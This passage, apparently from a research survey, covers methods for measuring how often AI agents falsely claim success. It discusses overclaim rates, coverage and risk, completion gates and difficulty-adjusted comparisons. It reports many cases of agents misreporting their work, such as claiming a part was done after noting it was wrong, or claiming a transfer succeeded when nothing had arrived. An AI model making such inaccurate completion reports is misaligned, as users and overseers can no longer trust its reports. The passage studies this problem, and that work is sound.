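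Because of these cases, researchers should fix the list of tasks before any agent runs, use it as the denominator for every agent, and record how each attempt ended. Each attempt then falls into one of six cells: verified success or failure, combined with a claim of success, a claim of failure or no claim. The main overclaim rate should divide by all verified failures, and researchers should report the number of silent failures beside it. Readers can then calculate the rate among failures where the agent made a claim, as well as the lower and upper limits on the overclaim rate. Researchers should list the causes of silence separately, since a step limit, a refusal and a lost connection need different fixes.

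*Finding the Right Fit* follows part of this rule. It divides each agent's score by the total number of tasks and scores any task without a valid outcome as zero, so an agent can't raise its score by crashing on hard tasks. To apply the rule to self-reports, the paper would also need to include the number of attempts that ended without a report in each of its 66 configurations.

A fixed list still allows some exclusions. Kumar and colleagues dropped 8 of OSWorld's 369 tasks because they did not have the login details those tasks needed. The tasks failed during setup, before the agent had done anything, and were dropped for both agents, so excluding them can't favour the agent that goes silent more often.

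Smyth and colleagues repeated eight runs in which open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had returned no review. These were only 2% of those models' 400 runs, so repeating them can hardly have affected the results. But if researchers repeat attempts until a report appears, they remove the attempts that ended without one from the data and don't report how often this happened. A rerun is easiest to defend when something outside the agent, such as a failed server, clearly caused the problem and the published record still includes the original ending.

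Counting every ending does lower some agents' scores for faults that are not theirs. Kimi K3's low score in PI partly reflects the provider's stream errors, and a user with a better connection could expect better results from the same model. If the researchers list those 25 runs by cause, that user can exclude them, but no reader can restore runs that the researchers have already dropped.

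## Comparing agents that claim success more or less often

An agent can reach high claim precision by reporting success only on easy tasks. If Kumar and colleagues' desktop pipeline discarded every success claim made after more than ten steps, its precision would rise from 80.7% to 88%. The agent's work would be no better, and the user would lose every correct claim from a longer run.

The joint overclaim rate, the share of all attempts that end in a false success claim, favors agents that claim success less often. An agent that never claims success scores zero. On the robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 has a lower joint rate than GPT-6 Astra because it made only five success claims, although Astra's claims were correct more often (54 of 57, against 4 of 5).

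*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models that may decline to answer questions. One answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all the questions, the first model gets about 5% right and 0.05% wrong, while the second gets 72% right and 8% wrong. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about.

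### Coverage and risk

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that can decline to classify an input. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rule for rejecting inputs and a general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it rejects. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define two quantities for these systems. Let *g* be 1 when the system accepts its own answer and 0 when it rejects it, let *ℓ* be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let E stand for the average over all inputs:

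coverage = E[*g*]

risk = E[*ℓ* × *g*] / E[*g*]

Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To apply this to agents, we treat the finished work as the answer and a success claim as the decision to let it through. Coverage is then the claim rate, and risk is one minus claim precision:

coverage = Pr[*d*] = (*S* + *O*) / *N*

risk = Pr[not *pass* | *d*] = *O* / (*S* + *O*)

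For the invented agent, coverage is 75% and risk is 24%. Declared failures and attempts without a claim both count as rejected.

Risk means little without coverage because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, a system can achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. An agent with higher coverage and lower risk than another is better on both measures. If both its coverage and its risk are higher, the choice depends on how much a false claim harms the user. An agent that claimed exactly its successes would have zero risk and a coverage equal to its success rate.

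*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) distinguishes this "selective risk" from "generalized risk", the probability that a case is both wrong and accepted. Selective risk is the relevant measure for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. Generalized risk covers every case that enters the system, including those it will reject. For agents, generalized risk is the joint overclaim rate, the share of all tasks that the agent fails but reports as complete.

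### Points and curves

An agent that only says "done" or "not done" has one coverage value and one risk value, which give a single point on a graph of risk against coverage. Discarding some of its "done" claims at random would lower coverage and leave expected risk unchanged, so the joint overclaim rate would fall without any decision improving.

To draw a curve, the researcher has to vary how readily the agent claims success. If the agent states its confidence, the user can accept only reports above a threshold, and each threshold gives another point on the curve. The researcher can then compare two agents at the same coverage, for example on the 60% of attempts each agent was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues use this method to compare models trained to abstain, which give one point each, with models whose answers they filter using a separate confidence score.

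Researchers can also run an agent several times under stricter and looser rules for claiming success. But a stricter rule may lead the agent to check and repair its work more, so the runs can differ in the quality of the work as well as in the reporting.

An agent's stated confidence is useful only if it varies with the outcome. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study of mechanical parts, Qwen3.7-Max gave a confidence of 1.0 whatever the result, so no threshold could separate its passing parts from its failing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence separated them much better once the model had received measurements of its parts. For a randomly chosen pair of one passing and one failing part, the probability that the passing part had the higher confidence was 0.98, up from 0.72 when Haiku wrote the code in one go (ties count as half).

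A common summary of a curve is the area under it, which averages the risk over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, one of which fails, and we rank them by confidence from highest to lowest. Moving the failure from first place to second lowers the average selective risk by 0.1, but moving it from ninth to tenth lowers it by only 0.011. If we average generalized risk instead, each move lowers the average by 0.01. They found that switching to generalized risk substantially changed the ranking of confidence measures on five of six datasets.

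### Three ways of making a mechanical part

Rodrigues and colleagues tested how the setup around a model affects its claims. They wrote 13 tasks, each asking for a part such as a washer, a stepped shaft or a flange with a ring of bolt holes. Two asked the agent to modify existing code. The agent wrote Python code for a modelling program, which built the part and measured it exactly. A grader then made 122 checks across the tasks, of properties such as dimensions, hole positions and volume. A part passed only if it met every requirement within a published tolerance.

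Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every task three times in each arrangement. Each arrangement therefore had 156 attempts (13 tasks × 4 models × 3 attempts).

- **One go:** the model wrote the code and could add "DONE" and a confidence, but never saw the part.
- **Measurements first:** the harness ran the code and returned the part's size, volume, centre of mass and cylindrical features, without the target values or a verdict. The model could revise its code over four turns, and the harness accepted "DONE" only after the model had seen measurements of its latest code.
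- **Separate checker:** one copy of the model planned the part, a second wrote the code and a third compared the measurements with the specification. They had up to three rounds, and the checker's approval counted as the success claim.

We can rebuild the counts for each arrangement from the paper's success rate, claim rate and claim precision. With measurements first, for example, agents claimed success on 126 of 156 attempts (80.8%), and 121 of those claims (96.0%) were right. The success rate of 77.6% also gives 121 successful parts, so the agents claimed every success.

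| | One go | Measurements first | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success claims | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Overclaims | 55 | 5 | 4 |
| Successes without a claim | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Failures without a claim | 1 | 30 | 56 |
| **Total** | 156 | 156 | 156 |
| Success rate | 64.1% | 77.6% | 61.5% |
| Coverage (claim rate) | 98.1% | 80.8% | 57.1% |
| Risk (1 − precision) | 35.9% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
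| Joint overclaim rate | 35.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Overclaim rate | 98.2% | 14.3% | 6.7% |

These counts agree with the rest of the paper. The four models' success rates add up to 100, 121 and 96 parts, and the paper reports that the checker did not approve 11 correct parts.

The separate checker had a lower joint overclaim rate and a lower overclaim rate, but it made only one fewer false claim than the measurements-first agents and 36 fewer correct ones. The measurements-first agents had higher coverage and lower risk, although the difference in risk is too small to matter. If every correct claim is worth the same to a user, the checker is the better choice only when one false claim does more harm than 36 correct ones do good.

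Rodrigues and colleagues describe the two arrangements as different points on the same risk-coverage curve. Two points can't establish that they share a curve, and the agents did not do equally good work. The checker pipeline made 25 fewer correct parts, and in 53 of its 60 failures it never produced a valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that its coder crashed more often because it received the checker's comments instead of the modelling program's raw output.

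In these measurements, an attempt also used about 13 times as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) and about twice as many output tokens as one written in one go.

### Why only 22 of the 55 overclaims were silent

Rodrigues and colleagues' headline figure for the one-go agents is 22 silent failures, meaning false claims of success about valid solids. These agents made 55 false claims in total, but in the other 33 the code crashed or produced no valid part, so the user would notice the problem on running it. All 9 false claims in the other two arrangements were silent failures. An engineer who audited the grader would have passed 12 of the 31 silent failures across the three arrangements, 9 of them on a single task whose wording allowed two readings.

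The distinction affects how much of the rise in precision can be attributed to the measurements. If the harness had run the one-go agents' code and discarded claims about parts that did not build, 120 claims would have remained, 98 of them right, for a coverage of 76.9% and a precision of 81.7%. A build check alone would thus provide more than half of the rise in precision from 64.1% to 96.0%.

Agents with measurements also held back claims on parts that looked fine. Across the three arrangements, 25 parts were valid solids that failed a check and that no agent claimed as finished. The checker accounts for 3 of them and the one-go agents for at most 1, so the other 21 or 22 were among the 30 unclaimed failures in the measurements-first arrangement. The instructions gave the model no way to report failure, so these attempts ended when it ran out of turns. With more turns, it might have claimed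 some of these parts as finished.

Agents sometimes falsely claimed success even after seeing the measurements. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a flanged bushing whose central hole was 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. In its last message, it noted that the hole was half the required depth but still reported the part as done, with a confidence of 0.60.

### Testing the claim rule alone

Unlike the one-go agents, the measurements-first agents received feedback and had to read it before the harness accepted a claim. Rodrigues and colleagues separate the effects of these two differences with another 156 attempts under the older claim rule. In these attempts, the model received the same feedback but could send new code and "DONE" in the same message, which ended the attempt before it saw any measurements of that code.

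| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 121 |
| Claim precision | 67.6% | 96.0% |
| Silent failures | 14 | 5 |
| – Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 1 |
| – Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 0 |
| – DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 2 |
| – Qwen3.7-Max | 0 | 2 |

The agents under the old rule made 100 correct parts, the same number as the agents that received no feedback. Offering measurements was evidently not enough to raise the number, probably because the models often declared themselves done before reading them.

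The paper doesn't state how many claims the agents made under the old rule. If they claimed all 100 of their successes, a precision of 67.6% implies 148 claims, 48 of them false. Only 14 of the false claims were silent failures, so the other 34 would have been about code that produced no valid part. Much of the rise in precision would then come from the new rule making the model check whether its code had run.

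Rodrigues and colleagues ran the old rule for Sonnet and Qwen in September 2026, three months after the new one, and they reached Sonnet through a different provider. The models or their settings may have changed in the meantime, so the comparison between the rules is less reliable for these two. For Haiku and DeepSeek, which don't have this problem, silent failures fell from 10 to 3 in 78 attempts.

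The fall in silent failures from 14 to 5 is also only marginally significant (p = 0.056), and Qwen's count went up. The evidence for the rise in precision is much stronger (p < 10⁻⁹).

### Fewer claims, better claims and better work

An agent can make fewer false claims in three ways. It can claim success less often, choose better which attempts to claim, or fail less. Zhang and colleagues derive an exact formula for separating the last two at a fixed coverage *c*:

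risk = *r*₀ / *c* − *G*(answers) − ((1 − *c*) / *c*) × *G*(withholding)

Here *r*₀ is the share of wrong answers before the change, when the model answers everything. *G*(answers) is the number of wrong answers the change corrected minus the number of correct answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. *G*(withholding) is the share of withheld questions that the model got wrong before the change.

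Zhang and colleagues used the formula on a method that trains models to answer factual questions correctly and to abstain when unsure. They compared it with an untrained model at the same coverage, using a separate confidence score to filter out that model's less certain answers. With the best confidence score, 84.6% of the answers the filter withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for the trained model. The trained model still had a lower risk, but only because it answered more questions correctly. Researchers who reported only the risk could easily have credited the improvement to better abstention.

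The formula requires matching each attempt before the change with the same attempt after it. For the mechanical parts, a simpler version needs only the totals. We start with the 55 false claims made in one go and change one thing at a time.

| False claims in 156 attempts | Measurements first | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Code written in one go | 55 | 55 |
| With this arrangement's work, if agents claimed every attempt | 35 | 60 |
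| With this arrangement's number of claims, chosen at random | 28.3 | 34.2 |
| Actual false claims | 5 | 4 |

The first step replaces the work. Agents that saw measurements failed 35 times, so they would have made only 35 false claims even if they had claimed success on every attempt. The second step reduces the number of claims from 156 to 126 but picks them at random, which leaves an average of 35 × 126/156 = 28.3 false claims. The third step uses the agents' actual claims.

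For the measurements-first agents, better work therefore removed 20 false claims, claiming less often removed about 7, and choosing better what to claim removed about 23. For the checker, slightly worse work added 5 false claims, claiming less often removed about 26, and choosing better removed about 30. Changing the order of the first two steps, work quality and claim frequency, would shift two or three claims between them.

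The second step does not change precision, because withholding claims at random removes correct and false claims in the same proportion. With measurements first, precision rose from 64.1% to 77.6% through better work, then to 96.0% through better choices about when to claim success. With the checker, it fell to 61.5% and then rose to 95.5%. The final figures are almost the same, but only the measurements-first agents also made more good parts.

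### How reliable an agent's own checks are

Command-line agents usually have to choose their own tests, whereas the agents in the parts study could rely on a fixed set of exact measurements. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three runs per task.

In each run, the researchers located the first moment at which the agent had a complete solution, whether or not it was correct. They rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader on it. Three language models read the transcript and labelled the result of the agent's next check as an error, no error or unresolved. In one run, GLM-5.2 completed a mathematical proof and then compiled it. The compiler rejected the proof, which counts as an error, and the agent repaired it.

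The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. The table gives the average over the ten models and two individual results.

| | Average | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution was correct | 31.9% | 12.0% | 49.2% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% | 69.8% | 49.6% |
| Error signals that were right | 92.7% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| No-error signals that were right | 51.5% | 29.8% | 64.2% |
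| Correctly detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% | 75.5% |

An error signal was right 93% of the time, but a no-error signal only 52% of the time. Some of this difference arises because about 68% of the first solutions were wrong, so an error signal given at random would have been right 68% of the time. A no-error signal still raised the chance that a solution was correct from 32% to 52%.

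GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than Qwen3.5-9B did, but its no-error signals were right more than twice as often because it made fewer errors. A correct solution was about three times as likely as a wrong one to get a no-error signal for Qwen, and about 1.8 times as likely for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's errors may have been harder to find.

The 52% is not the precision of the agents' final reports, because these signals are not success claims and an agent that finds an error can keep working. On average, the share of correct solutions rose from 31.9% at the first complete version to 57.3% at the end. The 52% still suggests that requiring an agent to check its work before claiming success will help much less when the agent picks the check than when the harness supplies exact measurements.

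*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of sending a coding agent back to check or continue its work when it tried to finish. Each method raised average accuracy on a set of Terminal-Bench tasks, by 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, but all except one lowered it for at least one of the seven models. The exception was an early rejection of the agent's first attempt to finish. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a website deployment by publishing test content, left that content in place and failed. The study measured only whether the final work was correct, so it doesn't show whether the extra checks made the agents' claims more precise.

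### Gates that accept or reject a claim

A completion gate is a check that the harness runs before it accepts a claim. *Bounded Loops* (2026) defines two error rates for such a gate. The false-accept rate *α* is the share of defective work that the gate passes, and the false-reject rate *β* is the share of sound work that it rejects. *Bounded Loops* argues that researchers must report both, because a gate that rejects everything has an *α* of zero but is worthless.

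If a gate's two error rates are measured on work that an agent has claimed as finished, its effect on coverage and risk can be calculated directly from them. Suppose the invented agent makes 57 correct claims and 18 false ones, and the gate accepts 20% of false claims (*α*) and rejects 10% of correct ones (*β*). On average, 51.3 correct claims and 3.6 false ones pass. Precision rises from 76% to 93%, and coverage falls from 75% to 55%. This calculation holds only if the gate's decision is final, because if the agent can continue after a rejection, the gate also affects the work it produces.

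*Coati* (2026), a system for agents that operate mobile apps, audits each claim and lets the agent continue. Without the audit, 9 of 112 success claims in one trial were false (8.0%). With it, 16 of 299 accepted claims in three trials were false (5.4%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The audited trials averaged about 5 false claims and 94 correct ones, compared with 9 and 103 in the trial without the audit.

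The audit rejected 61 claims. The agent later solved 40 of those tasks and reported failure on the other 21. Some of the 40 may already have been correct when the audit rejected them, so the audit may have led to fewer than 40 repairs. In one run, the agent had correctly changed six items in an app, but an auditor that relied on the final screen rejected the claim three times because the screen could not show all six at once. In another, the agent had hidden only one of six sold listings, but an audit of the final screen accepted its claim because the other five were further down the page.

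### Self-reports and gated reports on a data service

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) compared agents' own reports with several other ways of deciding whether a task is complete. Seven models worked on a real data service that stores files at several sites. In the placement task, the agent had to copy a file to another site and confirm that it had arrived. A verifier outside the agent's session checked the site every 3 seconds, and the attempt counted as a success if the complete file was there within 30 seconds. Each model made eight attempts, 56 in total.

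For each method, the study's table reports false passes (FP), which are failed attempts that the method accepts, and false alarms (FA), which are successful attempts that it rejects or can't decide on. Both percentages are out of all 56 attempts, so the FP percentage for self-reports is a joint overclaim rate, not the false-positive rate of an ordinary confusion matrix.

The verifier passed 33 of the 56 attempts and failed 23. Agents claimed success on 24 of the passed attempts and 21 of the failed ones (false passes). They did not claim success on the other 9 passed attempts (false alarms) or the other 2 failed ones. The published 38% is the share of all 56 attempts that were false passes, but the overclaim rate is their share of the 23 failed attempts, or 91%. We can convert the other methods' results in the same way.

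| Who or what decides | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 24 | 21 | 80.4% | 46.7% |
| No failed call or health alarm | 32 | 14 | 82.1% | 30.4% |
| A language model that reads the transcript | 13 | 0 | 23.2% | 0% |
| One look at the service when the agent reports | 33 | 1 | 60.7% | 2.9% |

The agents' success claims were right 53% of the time, below their overall success rate of 59%. A success claim was therefore weak evidence of failure, although with only 11 unclaimed attempts this may be due to chance. In 20 of the 21 false claims, the agent had looked at the service before reporting. Some agents saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway, while others mistook a successfully submitted transfer for a finished one. In four or five cases (the paper's counts differ), the file arrived too late.

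The transcript reader made no false acceptances, so it would rank first of the four by precision or the joint rate. But it accepted only 13 of the 33 successes. On a second task, deleting a file from every site, it accepted none of the 56 attempts, 40 of which had succeeded. A single check of the service, which worked well for placement, accepted 9 of the 16 failed deletions.

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran new attempts in which the verifier had to confirm a claim before it was accepted. If the file had not arrived by the deadline, the system waited longer or called the agent again with the correct destination, for up to three rounds. Of 112 placement attempts, half with an artificial network delay, 109 ended in an accepted claim and 3 as unverified. Later observations contradicted none of the 109.

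The 100% precision is limited evidence that the claims of success were correct, because the gate and the later observations tested the same condition. The observations show that the files stayed in place, but a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed both checks.

The gate increased the number of completed tasks by giving agents more time or another try. Without the delay, all 56 gated attempts eventually succeeded, compared with 33 of 56 without a gate, but only 27 of the gated attempts met the original deadline. Of the other 29, 16 succeeded after the system called the agent again and 13 after it just checked again. For the two Anthropic models, whose costs the study recorded, the gate raised costs by 5% to 17%.

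In a separate comparison without a gate, Orzechowski and colleagues told some agents the exact destination, the condition for success and the deadline, and instructed them to keep checking until the file arrived or time ran out. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 attempts. The other agents claimed success on all 23 of their failures, and the informed agents did so on 6 of their 8. False claims therefore fell by 17, but 15 of those came from the drop in failures and only 2 from agents that failed and did not claim success.

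## Comparing agents that succeed at different rates or on different tasks

An agent that succeeds more often will usually have higher claim precision, even if it admits no larger a share of its failures. Kumar and colleagues' stronger desktop agent was right in 80.7% of its claims of completion, compared with 44.9% for the weaker agent. But the stronger agent also completed 80.3% of the tasks, while the weaker one completed only 31.3%.

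Medical tests raise the same problem. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test that detects 90% of people with a condition and clears 80% of those without it. Where half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are right. Where only 5% have it, 19% of the same test's positive results are right. Comparing two tests by the share of their positive results that are right is therefore valid only if the condition is equally common in both populations.

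### Restating precision at a shared success rate

One remedy is to keep each agent's reporting habits as measured and calculate what its precision would be at a success rate *q* that is the same for both. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed a correction of this kind for classifiers, because metrics based on precision depend heavily on the share of positives in the data. For agents, *q* replaces the agent's own success rate in the formula for claim precision:

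precision at *q* = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

As before, *r* is the share of successes that the agent claims and *f* is its overclaim rate. The table shows the calculation for the two desktop agents at *q* = 50%, using 1,000 imagined attempts, of which 500 succeed and 500 fail.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of successes claimed, *r* | 267/290 = 92.1% | 96/113 = 85.0% |
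| Overclaim rate, *f* | 64/71 = 90.1% | 118/248 = 47.6% |
| Correct claims on 500 successes | 460 | 425 |
| False claims on 500 failures | 451 | 238 |
| Precision at 50% success | 460/911 = 50.5% | 425/663 = 64.1% |

At equal success rates, the order reverses, and the weaker agent's claims would be right more often. The choice of 50% as the shared rate affects the size of the gap but not its direction. If both agents succeeded 80.3% of the time, the weaker agent's precision would be 87.9%, against 80.7% for the stronger one. When *q* is the same for both agents, their precision differs only because of the likelihood ratio *r* / *f*, so restated precision ranks agents in the same order as that ratio, on a scale that is easier to read.

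It also has the same weaknesses. If nearly all of the weaker agent's 147 attempts without a success claim ran out of steps, excluding them makes *r* and *f* both 100% and the restated precision 50%, so the weaker agent's advantage may come from the step limit alone.

### Whether the two rates stay fixed

The calculation is valid only if *r* and *f* stay the same when the success rate changes. A shift from easy to hard tasks could change all three.

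The stronger agent's claims were right 88% of the time when they came within ten steps and 41% of the time when they came after more than fifty. This difference does not by itself establish run length as a counterexample, because precision would also fall if long runs succeeded less often while *r* and *f* stayed constant.

Kumar and colleagues report that the agent solved 77.0% of the tasks within fifty steps and 80.3% in total, so only 12 of its 290 successes took longer. If all 12 ended in a claim, a precision of 41% implies about 17 false claims after fifty steps. Another six attempts reached the step limit without a claim, so about 34% of the long runs succeeded. If three of the 12 successes ended without a claim, the same calculation gives 39%. In both cases, the precision of late claims is only slightly above the success rate of long runs, and the same is true across all the agent's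 attempts. Under the formula, most of the fall in precision from 88% to 41% therefore follows from the lower success rate of long runs.

Advani's AppWorld results are better evidence against fixed rates, because the overclaim rate itself fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. The agents never wrote "fail" after a success, so *r* is 100% for attempts with a status. At 50% success, restated precision would be 53% with the overclaim rate from the easiest tasks and 59% with the rate from the hardest.

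The rate of false success claims also varies with the kind of task. Agents falsely claimed success in 94.5% of their failures on tasks with the music app Spotify and 65.2% of those with Amazon. Advani suggests that a failure is harder to hide when the task requires a concrete change, such as placing an order, while many Spotify tasks mainly involve reading information. At 50% success, these two rates give precisions of 51% and 61%, a difference that correcting for the success rate alone would miss.

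The stronger desktop agent had a higher overclaim rate on harder tasks, the opposite of the pattern in AppWorld. It did worst on tasks that involved several applications, solving 65 of 93. It claimed success on 27 of its 28 failures there (96%), compared with 37 of 43 (86%) on all other tasks. With so few failures, the difference may be due to chance, but researchers can't assume that one adjustment for difficulty will suit every benchmark.

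### The spectrum effect in medicine

Medical researchers have studied the same assumption for decades. In their terms, a verified success corresponds to having the disease, the share of successes that the agent claims is the test's sensitivity, and the overclaim rate is one minus its specificity. Sensitivity and specificity often vary, although textbook calculations often treat them as fixed properties of a test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why they vary.

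Many diseases are a matter of degree. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for example, when blood glucose exceeds a cut-off. Any measurement contains some error, which rarely matters for someone far from the cut-off but can easily put someone close to it on the wrong side. A test's error rates therefore depend on how many people are near the cut-off, which usually changes with the prevalence of the disease.

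Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated changes in how common a disease is by raising or lowering the average value of the underlying trait while holding the cut-off constant. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

The same mechanism could apply to agents. On easy tasks, or with a strong agent, a failed attempt may miss the requirements by a small detail that the agent can overlook. On hard tasks, more of the failures may be obvious enough that even a careless check would find them. This fits AppWorld's higher overclaim rate on easy tasks, but so do other explanations, such as agents stopping sooner when a task looks simple.

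If the mechanism also applies to the desktop agents, the restated figures overcorrect for both. Lowering the stronger agent's success rate from 80.3% to 50% would add more obvious failures, some of which the agent might admit, so its precision would be higher than 50.5%. Raising the weaker agent's success rate from 31.3% to 50% would leave it with subtler failures, so its precision would be lower than 64.1%. The true gap at equal success rates could be much smaller than the calculated one or favour the stronger agent.

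A hypothetical case from Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrates how large such errors can be. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection, which about 10% of the relevant patients have. One study compared infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tested the general population and found 72% and 92%. At the correct prevalence of 10%, the first study's figures imply that 78% of positive results are right, and the second's imply 50%. The first study's figures were too high for the doctor's patients because it compared clearly ill people with people who had no reason to be infected. A benchmark containing only flawless and hopeless pieces of work would have the same problem.

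Such corrections don't always fail. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) also point out that changes in these two rates distort the probability of disease after a test only if they change the likelihood ratios. In their data on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test, several characteristics affected sensitivity or specificity, but only some affected the likelihood ratios. An agent's restated precision would likewise stay correct if *r* and *f* rose or fell by the same factor. In AppWorld, *r* stayed at 100% while *f* changed, so the likelihood ratio rose from 1.13 on the easiest tasks to 1.43 on the hardest.

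### Comparing agents within levels of difficulty

Researchers can partly avoid this problem by grouping tasks by difficulty and comparing the agents within each group. This matters even when both agents receive the same tasks, because a weak agent fails many more of the easy tasks than a strong one does. Their overall overclaim rates therefore average over different mixtures of failures.

In the invented example below, each agent attempts 100 easy and 100 hard tasks.

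| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaims on easy tasks | 9 of 10 failures (90%) | 51 of 60 failures (85%) |
| Overclaims on hard tasks | 33 of 60 failures (55%) | 45 of 90 failures (50%) |
| Overclaims on all tasks | 42 of 70 failures (60%) | 96 of 150 failures (64%) |
| Average with equal weight for each level | 72.5% | 67.5% |

The strong agent has a higher overclaiming rate than the weak agent at both difficulty levels, but a lower rate overall. This is because both agents overclaim most on easy tasks, which account for only a seventh of the strong agent's failures but two-fifths of the weak agent's. Giving the two levels the same weights for both agents removes this difference, and the strong agent then has the higher overall rate.

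Here, every choice of weights gives the same order, because the strong agent has the higher rate at both levels. If each agent had the higher rate at one level, the ranking would depend on the weights, and users could choose weights that match their own work. For example, the overall rate of 35.6% in tau2-bench includes the telecom tasks, where false successes were rare. For a company whose work resembles the airline and retail tasks, the more relevant figure is the rate among the other 1,288 failures, of which 601 (46.7%) were false successes.

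This method makes the estimated rates less precise, because each level contains only part of the data. The strong agent in the example failed just ten easy tasks, so one different report would move its rate there by ten percentage points. Real counts can be even smaller. Kumar and colleagues' stronger agent failed one task in the code editor, two in the email program and two in the media player. If an agent fails no tasks at some level, it has no overclaim rate there, and researchers must merge that level with another or leave it out for both agents.

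The levels also need to be based on the tasks rather than the attempts. Run length would be a poor choice because it depends partly on the agent. The stronger desktop agent's successful runs had a median length of 10 steps, while the weaker agent often ran to the 100-step limit. Runs of more than 50 steps are therefore unusual for the stronger agent but routine for the weaker one. Difficulty ratings set before the test, like AppWorld's, avoid this problem, but tasks with the same rating can still differ in how easily an agent can check its result.

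### Pairing attempts and comparing shared failures

Running both agents on the same tasks removes differences in the mixture of tasks without having to rate their difficulty. By this comparison, a user whose work resembles the desktop tasks should prefer the stronger agent, which made 64 false claims to the weaker one's 118. The comparison requires no assumption about *r* or *f*, but it can't show which agent is more candid.

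To compare candour, researchers can keep only the tasks that both agents failed. Suppose there are 50 such tasks, and both agents overclaim on 20, only the first on 15, only the second on 5, and neither on 10. The first agent's overclaim rate on these tasks is 35/50 and the second's is 25/50. The difference comes entirely from the 20 tasks on which their reports disagree.

The published totals for the desktop agents do not allow this comparison, which needs task-by-task results showing which tasks both agents failed. If the failures were unrelated, we would expect about 49 shared ones (71 × 248 / 361). The true number is probably higher, since Kumar and colleagues found that the two agents had trouble with largely the same applications. With 49 shared failures, the stronger agent must have overclaimed on at least 42, because it failed only seven tasks without claiming success. The weaker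 agent could have overclaimed on any number of them, from none to all 49.

This method would discard about 200 of the weaker agent's 248 failures, and the remaining tasks would be harder than the benchmark as a whole. Fewer tasks remain as the stronger agent improves. The set of remaining tasks also depends on which two agents are compared, so comparing three agents in pairs could produce results that do not fit into a single ranking.

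Two agents can also fail the same task in different ways. One may never have found the right menu, while the other did everything correctly except saving the file under the required name. The second failure is easier to overlook, so a higher overclaim rate on shared tasks can still reflect the quality of the agent's work.

### The failures that remain

When an agent fixes the faults it notices, its overclaim rate can rise even if it is just as willing to admit failure, because the failures that remain are the ones it overlooked.

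*Variation in Verification* (2025) provides evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. The study paired 15 models that solved problems with 15 that judged whether the solutions were correct. Judges accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but they rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger models than from weaker ones. Weaker models more often made surface-level errors that judges could easily catch, such as contradicting themselves.

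This design separates how hard errors are to find from how good the judge is at finding them, which self-reports mix together. If the same judge misses more errors when the solutions come from a stronger model, the errors must be harder to find, because the judge has not changed. But the judges assessed written solutions to problems, whereas an agent can test its own work before reporting and may be reluctant to give up on it. The result supports the idea that the remaining failures are subtler, but it doesn't show how much of any agent's overclaim rate this explains.

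The two desktop agents failed in different ways. The weaker one tended to loop, returning to screens it had already seen and repeating its actions and thoughts. The stronger agent's failed runs often looked orderly. In one document-editing task, it correctly carried out a plan that was based on wrong assumptions about the required style and would have scored 0.29. With the right content, the same executor scored 0.99, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

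Kumar and colleagues also built a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent's run becomes unusually long, repetitive or erratic. At a setting that wrongly flagged 6.6% of successful attempts, it detected 17 of the stronger agent's 28 failures on tasks that used several applications. It detected only 2 of 9 failures in the browser and none of the 5 in the media player and word processor. The failures it missed typically ended quickly with a confident false claim.

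The number of output tokens, however, was about equally useful for detecting both agents' failures. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful attempt, the researchers found that the probability that the failed one had more output was 0.80 for the stronger agent and 0.82 for the weaker. How detectable a failure is depends on who is checking and what information they have, and an agent that does not notice its mistake may still produce unusually long output.

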